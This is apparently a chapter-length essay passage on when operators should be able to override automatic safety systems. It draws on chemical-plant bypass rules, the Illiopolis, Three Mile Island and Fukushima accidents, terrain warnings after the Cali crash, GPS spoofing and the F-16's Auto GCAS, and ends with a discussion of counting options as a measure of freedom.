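Most chemical plants can shut down and wait, which an airliner in flight can't do. Shutdown is then a safe state, one in which operators can leave the system without danger, and a needless automatic shutdown costs money but doesn't kill anyone. The case for denying operators an override is therefore much stronger in a plant than in a cockpit. It is not always strong enough, because protective equipment can act on a false reading, and engineers have sometimes been wrong about which state is safe.

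### How a plant's protective layer works

Suppose a pump is filling a tank with petrol. The normal control system adjusts the flow to keep the level near a target. A separate system only prevents overfilling. Its sensor measures the level, its logic unit compares the reading with a limit, and if the level is too high, the system closes a valve or opens the circuit breaker that powers the pump. Engineers call this a safety instrumented system. Each of its functions responds to one defined hazard with one specific action that puts the equipment into a safe state or keeps it there (Wolters Kluwer, 2017). Designers aim for each function to cut the risk by a factor of roughly 10, 100 or 1,000.

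The safety system is separate from the normal controls so that one fault can't disable both. If a single level gauge served both and stuck at half full, the controller would keep pumping and the trip would never act. The separation is often incomplete. The consultancy Kenexis notes that most safety systems share their operator screens with the normal controls, and that operators usually set a bypass (the deliberate disabling of a trip or interlock) through them.

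### What the rules allow

Plants need bypasses because technicians have to test and repair safety equipment, often while the process is running. The main international standard for safety systems in process plants is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61511. Its first part, *Functional safety* (2016), covers design, installation, operation and maintenance. In *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive tells inspectors to compare a major-hazard site's measures with IEC 61511 or an equivalent standard.

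The 2016 edition is still current. The full set of documents that IEC (2026) issued in February 2026 contains the same first part, with a 2017 amendment. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition of the parent standard, IEC 61508. The IEC draft clarifies that standard's scope on human factors, security and artificial intelligence.

IEC 61511 allows bypasses under certain conditions. The plant must set the longest time a safety system may stay in bypass for repair or testing while the process runs. It must also alert operators to the bypass, through an alarm or a procedure, and provide substitute protection, called "compensating measures" in the standard. According to clauses that Schneider Electric quotes, a plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that these measures reduce the risk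 enough. Operators must also be trained on every bypass switch.

Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis, discusses several of these clauses in a company podcast. He recommends treating each bypass as a temporary change to the plant, with its own risk review and approvals from the instrument engineers, operations and management. Software can send reminders when a bypass exceeds its time limit. That limit should match the duration engineers assumed when they calculated the trip's reliability. For repairs this is often 72 hours, which Marszal attributes to the weekend, because a device that fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon can then wait for Monday's day shift.

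If no other device can do the job during the bypass, a person has to. Marszal says the plant must then tell that person which measurement to watch, what value to act at, and what action to take, and must check that there is enough time to take it.

The standard is stricter about forcing, in which an engineer uses the programming software to fix a value inside the safety controller. The controller might then treat a tank as half full regardless of the sensor's reading. Marszal interprets the standard as allowing forcing only for maintenance, with a written procedure and restricted access. Operators may not use it to get a process past an inconvenient step.

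### What a bypass costs

Even a short bypass can account for most of a trip's failures. Let *f* be the chance that a working trip fails when the plant needs it, and *b* the share of the time it spends in bypass. If the need is equally likely at any time, the overall chance of failure is

P = b + (1 − b) × f

A trip that fails on 0.2% of demands and spends 1% of the year in bypass, or about 88 hours, has

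P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002 ≈ 0.012

It now fails on about 1.2% of demands, six times as often as before. The table gives the result for other amounts of time.

| Hours in bypass per year | Share of demands on which the trip fails | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 1 in 500 |
| 9 | 0.30% | 1 in 330 |
| 72 | 1.02% | 1 in 98 |
| 88 | 1.20% | 1 in 83 |
| 876 | 10.2% | 1 in 10 |

If one repair a year used the whole 72 hours, this trip would reduce risk by slightly less than the hundredfold that engineers may have promised. A more reliable sensor would hardly help, because at 88 hours the bypass causes more than four-fifths of the failures.

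Substitute protection can recover most of the loss. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits an operator's response to a basic safety alarm with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. If someone watching the tank caught nine out of ten dangerous rises during the bypass, the trip and the watcher together would fail on about 0.3% of demands instead of 1.2%. But a factor of 10 is the upper limit, and the watcher has the monitoring problem Bainbridge described.

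The formula also underestimates the failure rate when plants use bypasses at their most dangerous moments, such as start-ups. If demands were five times as likely per hour during a bypass as at other times, the same 88 hours would raise the failure rate to about 5%. In 2008 an explosion at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia followed a start-up that the company had begun too early, under pressure to resume production. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that a principal cause was the deliberate override of an interlock meant to stop workers from adding chemical residue to a vessel before filling it with clean solvent.

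Amol Deshpande, a process safety engineer at Total, writes in *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* that sites usually have bypass procedures but struggle to apply them. He blames safety information that isn't readily available, operators who don't know enough about the hazards, and a culture that puts production first.

### The wrong reactor at Illiopolis

The Formosa Plastics plant at Illiopolis, Illinois, had a bypass that anyone could use without others being able to tell. The plant made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas that workers handled as a liquid under pressure. On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator was washing out an empty reactor, D306, and next had to go to the lower floor to drain the water. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) concludes that he probably went instead to D310, which stood in the same position in another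 group of four reactors. D310 was full and running at about 70 pounds per square inch (psi).

An interlock held each reactor's bottom valve shut when the pressure was above 10 psi, so the valve on reactor D310 would not open. The operator probably thought it was faulty. He disconnected its air hoses and attached an emergency hose that worked the valve directly, bypassing the interlock. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped into the building. The operators upstairs, who didn't know about the bypass, tried to relieve the pressure instead of leaving. The gas exploded within about five minutes, killing five people, including the operator who had opened the valve.

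The emergency hose was for reactions that overheated. Operators could open the bottom valve and connect the reactor to an empty one, which would lower the pressure and avoid a release into the atmosphere. The pressure in such an emergency would always be above 10 psi, so the interlock would block this. Borden Chemical, the previous owner, had therefore added the bypass. Its procedure required a supervisor to authorise the bypass but not to be there when the operator used it.

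In 1992, Borden's own hazard review recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that the hose system require a supervisor's key. The company adopted neither recommendation. In February 2004, an Illiopolis operator used the hose without permission and emptied a running reactor into the wrong tank. Formosa retrained its staff and set a 1 April deadline for a new design. The people responsible couldn't agree on one, and the explosion happened three weeks after the deadline.

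The operator's mistake is easier to understand given what he could see. D310 was labelled, and lamps showed its valve positions. But the information on whether the reactor was running was upstairs, and operators on the lower floor did not normally carry radios. From where he stood, a working interlock looked the same as a jammed valve. A pressure gauge beside the valve might have been as effective as a lock.

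Locks have weaknesses too. Putting two locks on a valve and giving the keys to different people provides two independent checks only if the second person goes to look at the valve. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each bottom valve had two locks, and two operators held one key each. In May 2005 the control-room operator handed the second key to the cleaning operator, who went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and emptied it.

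The Chemical Safety Board thinks a site-wide bypass policy and physical control over the hoses would probably have prevented the deaths at Illiopolis. Formosa's other plants have since required a manager's signature for a bypass, a named alternative safeguard and a new review every 24 hours. That seems a reasonable compromise for planned work. There might not be time to get a signature when a reaction overheats, but a supervisor's key would have kept the emergency procedure available while making it much harder to use by mistake.

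### Cooling cut back at Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania openly overrode a safety system, believing they were protecting the plant. On 28 March 1979, the Unit 2 reactor lost its feedwater and tripped. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room lamp showed only that the electrical signal to open the valve had ended, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

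About two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were watching the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. They had learned in training not to let it fill completely, and the level was rising even though the reactor was losing water. After about two and a half minutes of injection, they shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The relief valve stayed open for more than two hours until someone closed a backup valve, and about half the core melted.

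The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages. The crew should have been warned about this mistake, because operators at Davis-Besse had also cut off the emergency cooling too soon when a relief valve stuck open there in September 1977. That reactor was at low power and the crew found the valve in about 20 minutes, so it suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, asked for clearer instructions to operators, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

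A control system that kept the pumps running whatever the operators did would have prevented the meltdown. But the pumps can also start when nothing is leaking, and if nobody could stop them, they would fill the system and force water out through the relief valves. In April 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore told plants of this type to let operators stop the pumps only if the low-pressure pumps had taken over, or if the pumps had run for 20 minutes and the cooling water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Operators kept their override but first had to check a measurement that would have exposed the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island.

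### The first 30 minutes

Nuclear designers also try not to depend on operators at the start of an accident, when people are most likely to misread it. International Atomic Energy Agency requirements call for enough automation that nobody has to act within a justified initial period. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation typically sets this period at 30 minutes. If a fault could become dangerous sooner, the safety systems should start and work without human help. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep the core cool for 72 hours without operator action, mainly by using gravity and natural circulation.

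An initial period like this gives operators time to think, but it does not stop them from interfering. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island required no operator action in their first five minutes. The British guidance therefore adds that staff should always be able to start a safety function but not to negate a correct safety action. This makes sense where starting a function by mistake does little harm but stopping it by mistake could be disastrous.

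A safety system can work as designed and still take the wrong action. At Davis-Besse in 1985, the protection system cut off the emergency feedwater, as designed, because an operator had pressed the wrong buttons, and the shift supervisor was right to overrule it. Equipment that can't distinguish a real emergency from a false signal also can't determine which overrides to block.

### Closed valves at Fukushima

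The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The reactor shut down at 14:46, and an isolation condenser began to cool it. The condenser carries steam from the reactor through a tank of water, where the steam condenses and flows back. It needs open valves but no pump, and its designers expected it to work for about eight hours without mains or generator power. According to *Analysis of isolation condenser behavior at Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi NPS*, a study by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, the condenser worked as designed and kept the water in the reactor near its normal level for about 50 minutes.

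The tsunami then flooded the electrical equipment. The condenser's pipes carried steam out of the containment, so a break in one could release radioactive material. To prevent this, an interlock closed the valves if it detected a break. It also closed them if the detection circuit lost power, because its designers had treated closed valves as the safe state. When the power failed, the interlock shut off the only system that could have cooled the reactor without power.

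*The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, concludes that the remaining open valves closed fully or almost fully. The control room had lost power to its indicators and valve controls, so the operators could not see that the valves had closed or reopen them from there. They had formal authority over the condenser but failed almost every test of effective authority that the airline accidents suggest. According to the Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017), the site director did not realise that the condenser had stopped until about 23:50, eight hours after the tsunami. If he had known sooner, he could have prepared earlier to pump in water from a fire engine.

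At 18:18 some battery power returned, and the operators opened two valves on one of the condenser's two circuits. They saw steam, which meant the condenser was working. At 18:25 they closed one valve again because the steam had stopped. TEPCO, the plant's owner, argues in *Comments concerning the page 2 article in the December 9 morning edition* (2011) that this made no difference, because its simulation had the water falling to the top of the fuel by 17:46. The company was responding to a newspaper report of another simulation, in which restarting the condenser within an hour of the tsunami would have prevented the meltdown.

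These two findings are consistent, because an hour after the tsunami was about 16:37, well before 17:46. If both simulations are roughly right, the operators had time to save the core but didn't know they needed to, and by the time the power came back it was too late. Neither result is certain, since the government inquiry warns that such simulations depend heavily on their assumptions. A later TEPCO study found that the condenser's tank was still 65% full months afterwards, compared with a normal 80%, and that the condenser could have gone on cooling the reactor if the valve had stayed open at 18:25, though by then this might not have saved the core.

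The Science Council of Japan suggests designing valves to stay where they are when power fails. Unit 2 had a cooling system of this kind, and it ran for about 70 hours after the tsunami. The council thinks the same design at Unit 1 would have kept the condenser running for about eight hours and delayed the meltdown. This is probably wrong about that afternoon, because the operators had been opening and closing a condenser valve by hand to stop the reactor from cooling too fast. The government inquiry presumes the valve was closed when the tsunami arrived, so it would have stayed closed. Still, the operators would have had one valve to open instead of several, and they would have known it was closed because they had closed it themselves.

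The operators also needed a way to open the valves without normal power. In 2006 and 2008, US regulators told their Japanese counterparts about emergency measures for a plant that loses all power in a terrorist attack, but the Japanese regulator did not pass these on to the power companies. The Science Council thinks such preparations might have let the operators reopen the condenser valves by hand.

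### A rule for allowing overrides

These accidents pull in different directions, but the same comparison applies to all of them. Each time a trip acts, the danger is either real or not. An override of a false trip saves the cost of a needless shutdown. An override of a real one leads to an accident. Allowing overrides therefore pays when

F × o_F × S > R × o_R × A

where

- F is the share of trips that are false, and R the share that are real;
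- o_F is the chance that operators override a false trip, and o_R the chance that they override a real one;
- S is the cost of a needless shutdown, and A the cost of the accident.

The left side is the average saving per trip, and the right side is the average loss. The table shows two cases with invented numbers. In both, nine out of ten trips are false, and the operators are good at telling false trips from real ones.

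| | Shutdown is safe | Shutdown is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips that are false | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of overriding a false trip | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of a needless shutdown | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Share of trips that are real | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of overriding a real trip | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of the accident | $100 million | $100 million |
| Average saving per trip from overrides | $144,000 | $14.4 million |
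| Average loss per trip from overrides | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Better policy | Forbid overrides | Allow overrides |

In the first plant the operators override only one real trip in 20, yet forbidding overrides is still much better. They would have to get that rate below about one in 70 before the savings from avoided shutdowns outweighed the accidents. An engineer can calculate this threshold without knowing how operators will behave, and then ask whether anyone could plausibly meet it with the displays and time available. At Three Mile Island no one plausibly could have, because the displays misled the crew.

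The second plant has the same operators and the same accident, but no safe state to shut down to. The automatic action might cut off a reactor's cooling or stop an aircraft's only working engine. A needless trip now costs a fifth as much as the accident. Because nine trips in ten are false and the operators rarely override a real one, they should be allowed to intervene. With these numbers, that holds whenever a needless trip costs more than about $694,000. Fukushima Unit 1 was an extreme example, because a dead circuit closed the valves without any evidence of a broken pipe, and closing them cut off the core's cooling.

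The rule treats every override of a real trip as an accident, although a second safeguard might still prevent one. It also puts a price on deaths, and many people would refuse to trade lives for production at any price. They can instead count only lives on both sides. The left side is then close to zero in a plant that can shut down safely, so overrides are almost never justified there. Without a safe shutdown, people may die either way, so the comparison is still necessary.

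### False trips

An operator can judge each trip before overriding it, but a bypass set in advance blocks real and false trips alike, so both o_F and o_R become 1 in the formula. For the plant with the safe shutdown, the saving rises to $180,000 per trip, while the loss rises to $10 million. A bypass also makes no use of an operator's skill at judging trips. A plant might therefore reasonably allow overrides but forbid bypasses.

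Frequent false trips make such bypasses tempting. If nine trips out of ten are false, an operator who assumes the next one is false will usually be right, and each needless shutdown brings extra work and probably questions from management. But operators who see many false trips are also likely to become worse at recognising real ones, so the formula can be misleading when a higher share of false trips appears to strengthen the case for overrides. Suppose that 99% of trips were false, and that operators therefore overrode 95% of the false trips and 80% of the real ones. Overrides would save an average of about $188,000 per trip but lose an average of $800,000.

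It is usually better to remove the false trips than to let people override them. A common method is to install three sensors and shut down only when at least two of them exceed the limit. If each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false high reading at a given moment, and the sensors fail independently, the chance of a false trip is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single sensor. The same arithmetic applies to missed dangers, so the plant gains on both counts. Technicians can also take one sensor out for testing while the other two keep the trip working, which removes one of the main reasons for a bypass. The benefit is smaller if the sensors can fail together, for example because they share a pipe that freezes.

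## When does automation give operators more control?

The trips and interlocks in chemical plants act on their own, so someone has to decide whether operators may overrule them. A terrain warning system in an aircraft does not raise that question because it only warns the pilots and leaves the climb to them. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which the crew unknowingly fly a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. Air Inter Flight 148 crashed this way, and the aircraft had no terrain warning system.

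### Looking down and looking ahead

The first ground proximity warning systems, mandatory for large US airliners from 1974, relied on a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below. They used changes in that height to calculate how fast the aircraft and the ground were closing. They also warned of a steep descent, a loss of height after take-off, or low flight without the wheels and flaps out.

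These systems gave little warning of steep terrain. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 240 knots (about 405 feet per second), 1,500 feet above a valley floor, toward a ridge that rises one foot for every two feet of distance. The height reading stays at 1,500 feet until the aircraft passes the foot of the ridge, then falls by about 200 feet per second. The aircraft will hit the slope less than eight seconds later unless the crew react and climb in the time left after the system detects the change.

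The early systems also had to stay quiet on normal landings. According to *CFIT* (2016), a study by IATA, the airlines' international trade association, they did this by becoming less sensitive once the aircraft was in its landing configuration. A crew descending steadily towards a hillside a few miles short of the runway might therefore get a late warning or none.

In the 1990s engineers at Honeywell added a map to the ground proximity warning system. The enhanced system compares the aircraft's position, ideally from GPS, with a database of terrain, obstacles and runways. It calculates two zones ahead of the aircraft. Terrain in one sets off a caution, and terrain in the other sets off a warning to pull up. The system also applies a minimum height that increases with distance from the runway, so it can warn a crew who are descending normally towards the wrong place. A small gap in coverage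 remains near the runway. In one of nine accidents that IATA studied in detail, an aircraft with the enhanced system hit the sea close to the runway without entering a warning zone.

### Twelve seconds at Cali

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, along a valley between mountains that rise to 14,000 feet in places. The flight was late, and the crew accepted a more direct approach that required a rapid descent. The first officer extended the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that reduce lift and add drag.

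The FAA's *Boeing 757-223* describes how the crew lost track of their position. The captain told the flight management computer to fly directly to Cali, which removed the points in between from the map, including the one where the new approach began. One of the pilots then entered "R", the paper chart's letter for Rozo, a beacon near the runway. The computer listed 12 beacons, but not Rozo. The first was Romeo, near Bogotá, about 150 miles away. A pilot selected it, and the autopilot turned the aircraft towards the mountains. The crew apparently didn't notice the turn for about a minute, and kept descending while they tried to work out where they were.

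The aircraft had an early type of warning system, which worked normally. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), it sounded 12 seconds before the recording ended. Within two seconds, the thrust and the nose were rising. The aircraft gained 436 feet from its lowest point and hit trees at the top of a ridge. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

The crew had not retracted the speedbrakes. The NTSB calculated that retracting them one second into the climb would have put the aircraft 150 feet above the point where it first hit the trees. If the first officer had also held the best climb angle steadily, that margin could have been 300 feet. Investigators could not establish whether retracting the speedbrakes alone would have saved the aircraft. The crew had full authority over their controls and reacted quickly, but 12 seconds of warning gave them no time to correct an ordinary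 slip. With a minute's warning, they would probably have cleared the ridge even with the speedbrakes out.

The NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate the enhanced system and require it if it proved effective. It also wanted the FAA to consider speedbrakes that retract automatically at high thrust, as they already did on the Airbus A330. Boeing's engineers warned that automatic retraction on the 757 could pitch the nose down, and that the pilot's correction could then bring it too far up.

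### What the accident record shows

The FAA required the enhanced system on most US turbine-powered passenger aircraft by March 2005. Fourteen months later, *SE001* (Potter, 2006) reported to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US safety group, that no US-registered aeroplane with the system had ever flown into terrain in this way. Two government-commissioned studies had found that the system could have prevented 95 to 100% of the accidents they analysed.

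That perfect record had ended by 14 August 2013, when a US cargo aircraft hit trees about a mile short of a runway at night, killing both pilots. The system gave a "sink rate" alert about 250 feet above the ground. The captain began to slow the descent and saw the runway a few seconds later, but the aircraft kept descending. The "too low terrain" alert came only after the aircraft hit the trees. Newer software would have given an earlier alert, though investigators could not tell whether the crew would have responded strongly enough.

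These figures for later years come from IATA and from NBAA (2026), the US trade association for business aviation. The first IATA row comes from its 2016 study, the second from *Controlled Flight Into Terrain*, and the third from the *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026).

| Aircraft | Period | Accidents | Deaths | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aircraft (IATA) | 2005–2014 | 67 | 1,346 | not given |
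| Commercial aircraft (IATA) | 2012–2021 | 25 | 323 | not given; 0.04 accidents per million flights in 2017–2021 |
| Commercial aircraft (IATA) | 2025 | 1 | 48 | 38.7 million |
| Business jets and turboprops (NBAA) | 2017–2025 | 38 | 114 | not given |

NBAA credits warning systems with a 98% reduction in such events at airlines over the past two decades, but does not give the counts behind that figure. IATA's numbers suggest a smaller fall of 85%, from an average of 6.7 accidents a year in 2005–2014 to one in 2025. By chance, the 2025 count could easily have been zero or two.

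NBAA's 38 accidents can't be converted to a rate without the number of flights. They average about four a year, more than IATA counted in 2025, and business aircraft almost certainly make far fewer flights than airlines do. IATA excludes executive jets, so its good results are weak evidence about the safety of those jets.

### How much of the fall is due to the warnings?

The accident rate depends on two things that changed at about the same time:

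accidents per flight = *d* × (1 − *w*)

where *d* is the share of flights that head for terrain by mistake, and *w* is the share of those that a warning saves. Better navigation and training reduce *d*, while better warnings increase *w*. According to an Airbus analysis that Young (2025), in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, cites, the rate fell by a factor of seven between 1997 and 2017. If better navigation and training halved *d*, warnings must have cut the remaining accidents by a factor of 3.5. If they cut *d* by a factor of seven, better warnings contributed nothing. Accident counts alone can't separate the two. Young, a retired airline captain, gives much of the credit to modern cockpit displays, which improved navigation, together with the warnings.

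Comparing aircraft with and without ground proximity warning systems gives a little evidence of the equipment's benefit. Young describes a Dutch study of 156 accidents from 1988 to 1994, in which 75% of the aircraft had no such system. The difference in risk depends on how many flights lacked one. If 10% did, a flight without the system was 27 times as likely to have such an accident, but if half did, it was only three times as likely. Airlines that had not bought the equipment may also have had older instruments and less training, so even the lower figure could exaggerate the benefit.

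The best evidence would be a count of crews who were heading for the ground, heard a warning and climbed away. IATA says the number of aircraft landing safely after a warning is growing, but gives no total. The warnings probably account for a large share of the 98%, because they address exactly what went wrong at Cali. Other improvements also contributed by keeping crews from needing a warning.

### Why a warning can widen control

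A terrain warning system automates the stages of gathering and analysing information, and leaves the pilot to choose and act. This alone doesn't ensure a benefit, because people may stop looking for themselves, as they seem to have done in Bowden and colleagues' experiment. But a pilot at night or in cloud can't see the mountain, so the warning supplies missing information. At least in the enhanced version, it arrives while the pilot can still use it. The pilot also goes on flying and navigating as before, so no practised skill fades.

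The last point holds only if crews treat the system as a backup. They can also keep clear of terrain by following charts and minimum altitudes, and IATA tells pilots not to use the warning system as their main protection. After the Cali crash, the NTSB was similarly concerned that pilots who relied entirely on the computer's map, which did not show terrain, could lose track of how close they were to the ground.

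An autopilot affects the same risk differently, because it takes over the flying. On 16 November 2026 the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US group that deals mainly with private and other non-airline flying, warned that reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to terrain accidents. Walsh (2026) reports in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* that the committee noted an autopilot can hide ice or a fuel imbalance while it holds height and heading, much as the autopilot masked the imbalance on China Airlines 006. Some autopilots in small aircraft also can't relate the aircraft's position to the terrain.

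The committee estimates that general aviation has about 40 terrain accidents in a typical year, roughly half of them fatal. In a study of 41 accidents, 11 pilots had kept flying by visual rules into cloud or poor visibility. All 11 accidents were fatal, although six of the pilots were qualified to fly on instruments. The warning describes a plausible cause, but Walsh gives no figure for how many accidents involved an autopilot. According to the same briefing, better awareness technology has helped reduce these accidents.

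### Alarms that pilots don't act on

A warning restores control only if the pilot responds. In March 2026 Richard Meikle, who leads NBAA's working group on terrain accidents, said pilots' response rates in the industry data the group had reviewed were "generally quite poor", by day and night and over flat and mountainous ground. He suspects crews think they have more time than they do, or don't believe the warning. Pilots may also never have learned how the system decides when to warn. NBAA has begun a survey to find out more.

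Older Honeywell data look more encouraging. When pilots responded, they most often did so in about two seconds, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But the equipment stopped recording ten seconds after each alert, so the data exclude any slower responses.

Pilots have had good reason to doubt terrain alerts. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) summarises Honeywell's records of more than 18 million flights up to mid-2012. The most common cause of terrain alerts, at 44%, was a destination runway missing from the database, often because the airline had not updated it. Errors in the flight management computer's position caused another 13%, and crews flying close to terrain in clear weather caused 12%. Only about 2% involved a premature descent or flight towards terrain or an obstacle.

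At that rate, a crew who always obeyed would make about 49 unneeded climbs for each needed one. Like needless shutdowns in a plant, these are still worth accepting, because a climb usually takes only a few minutes and some fuel. IATA therefore tells crews at night or in cloud to follow a warning at once, without diagnosing it first. In daylight and clear weather they must also correct their path, but may stop once the alert ends or they are sure the path is safe.

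Repeated false alerts make that rule harder to follow. In one of the accidents IATA studied, investigators thought the captain might have heard warnings on the same approach before, in clear weather. Other pilots said they couldn't fly that approach without triggering the warnings. In several of the nine accidents, the first officer knew the aircraft was about to hit the ground when the captain apparently did not. IATA recommends procedures that let the pilot who isn't flying start a climb quickly, because noticing the danger is of little use to a pilot who lacks the authority to act.

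### False positions from false signals

Since those records ended, spoofing has become a new source of false alerts. A spoofing transmitter sends false satellite signals, and the aircraft's receiver calculates a position that may be hundreds of kilometres off. The warning system compares that position with its map and may wrongly detect a mountain ahead. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* describes crews hearing "Terrain ahead. Pull up!" while flying at a safe height.

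GPS spoofing nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to IATA figures in MiGFlug's *GPS Spoofing Up 193%*. BB.LV's *Aircraft Leap of a Thousand Miles* (2026) reports a rapid rise in Europe, particularly around the Baltic, citing data provided to the BBC. EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (July 2026) lists faulty terrain warnings among the possible effects of this interference.

The effects of false GPS signals can outlast the signals themselves. In GPS Daily's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots*, a manager at a European airline says crews must fly the emergency manoeuvre the first time the alarm sounds, even if they quickly see that it is false. If it sounds again and they have found no danger, they turn it off. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that some pilots had pulled up unnecessarily, and that preflight briefings sometimes told them to ignore the pull-up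 command or switch features off.

Switching off the forward-looking alarm normally leaves the older functions working, because they rely on the radio altimeter. The crew then have roughly the protection the Cali crew had. A false position could also prevent a warning by placing an aircraft over flat country when it is really among mountains. In its 2019 guidance, IATA advised airlines to connect GPS directly to the warning system because this reduces false alerts, but the same connection lets in false positions.

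It isn't clear how much spoofing has weakened pilots' responses. RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* warns that false alerts reduce crews' confidence and can delay their reactions, which is likely but hard to measure. IATA recorded a single terrain accident in 2025, which shows no surge in crashes, but with numbers this small, a doubling of the risk could go unnoticed for years.

### When the aircraft pulls up by itself

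The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes the controls if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't pull up. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force developed the system, which entered service in 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it predicts a collision from the aircraft's position, its performance and a terrain map. It waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it, and gets the controls back once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

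The last moment depends heavily on speed. Ignoring the time needed to roll level and build up the pull, the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is roughly

*h* = *V*² × (1 − cos γ) / ((*n* − 1) × *g*)

where *V* is its speed, γ the angle of the dive, *n* the pull in multiples of *g*, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. In a 50-degree dive at 652 knots, a 5 g pull needs about 3,400 feet. At half that speed it needs only about 840. A fixed trigger height would be too low for the first dive or would interfere needlessly in the second.

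The speed in the first example comes from a real recovery. A student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived towards the ground. According to Fighter Sweep, Auto GCAS began to pull out at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The episode lasted just under 30 seconds from loss of control to recovery. Most such blackouts last far longer than a fighter takes to reach the ground.

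Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in service, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the figures at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. A few of these pilots might have pulled up in the final second without it, but an unconscious pilot could not have. The US Navy was preparing to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026), and the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) reported in December that Israel's F-16s would get it too.

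Auto GCAS handles every stage of the task, from detecting the danger to flying the aircraft, so it is much more automated than a warning. Yet it takes almost no control from the pilot, because an unconscious pilot has none to lose and a conscious pilot who has run out of time has very little. The system produces an outcome that practically every pilot would choose, then returns the aircraft with the pilot's options intact.

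Auto GCAS works because its goal is clear and it intervenes late and briefly. *Crew awareness of authority over systems affecting flight path energy*, a position paper from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, says pilots must be able to override such systems instantly. Auto GCAS has an override, but the pilots who most need the system are in no state to use the override.

Young suggests that similar technology could reach airliners, especially if they fly with smaller crews. But an airliner can't pull 5 g. At 2.5 g, the limit that envelope protection sets on an A320, the formula gives about 2.7 times the height loss of a 5 g pull-up at the same speed and dive angle. The system would therefore have to act earlier, when the pilots might still be planning their own recovery. A spoofed position could then make the aircraft climb while passengers are out of their seats, rather than just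 set off a false alarm.

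## How can options multiply while an operator's control shrinks?

Auto GCAS gives an F-16 pilot one more possible outcome, a recovery, and takes almost none away. Other machines add outcomes but make each one harder to choose. If engineers expand a control panel from four commands to sixteen, the operator may pick the wrong command more often, take longer to find the right one, or have a computer overrule the choice. A measure of whether the operator has gained or lost control must weigh these losses against the extra options.

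### Counting options

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three rules for comparing sets of options:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

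They proved that anyone who accepts all three rules must rank sets only by the number of options they contain. Suppose one commuter can only take a blue bus and another can only drive. They are equally free under the first rule. If both can now also take a red bus, they are still equally free under the third rule, so a blue bus and a red bus offer as much freedom as a car and a red bus. Most people would disagree, because the second bus adds almost nothing to the first.

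Amartya Sen thought the problem went deeper than the third rule. He replied in the same journal issue, in part of *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990). As the philosopher Martin van Hees summarises it, Sen's objection is that counting options neglects people's preferences, and how free someone is depends partly on what they want. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed rankings that take preferences into account. Van Hees himself thinks preferences determine how valuable a person's freedom is but aren't needed to define freedom. This distinction is useful in a control room, where an operator can have many options and little use for most of them.

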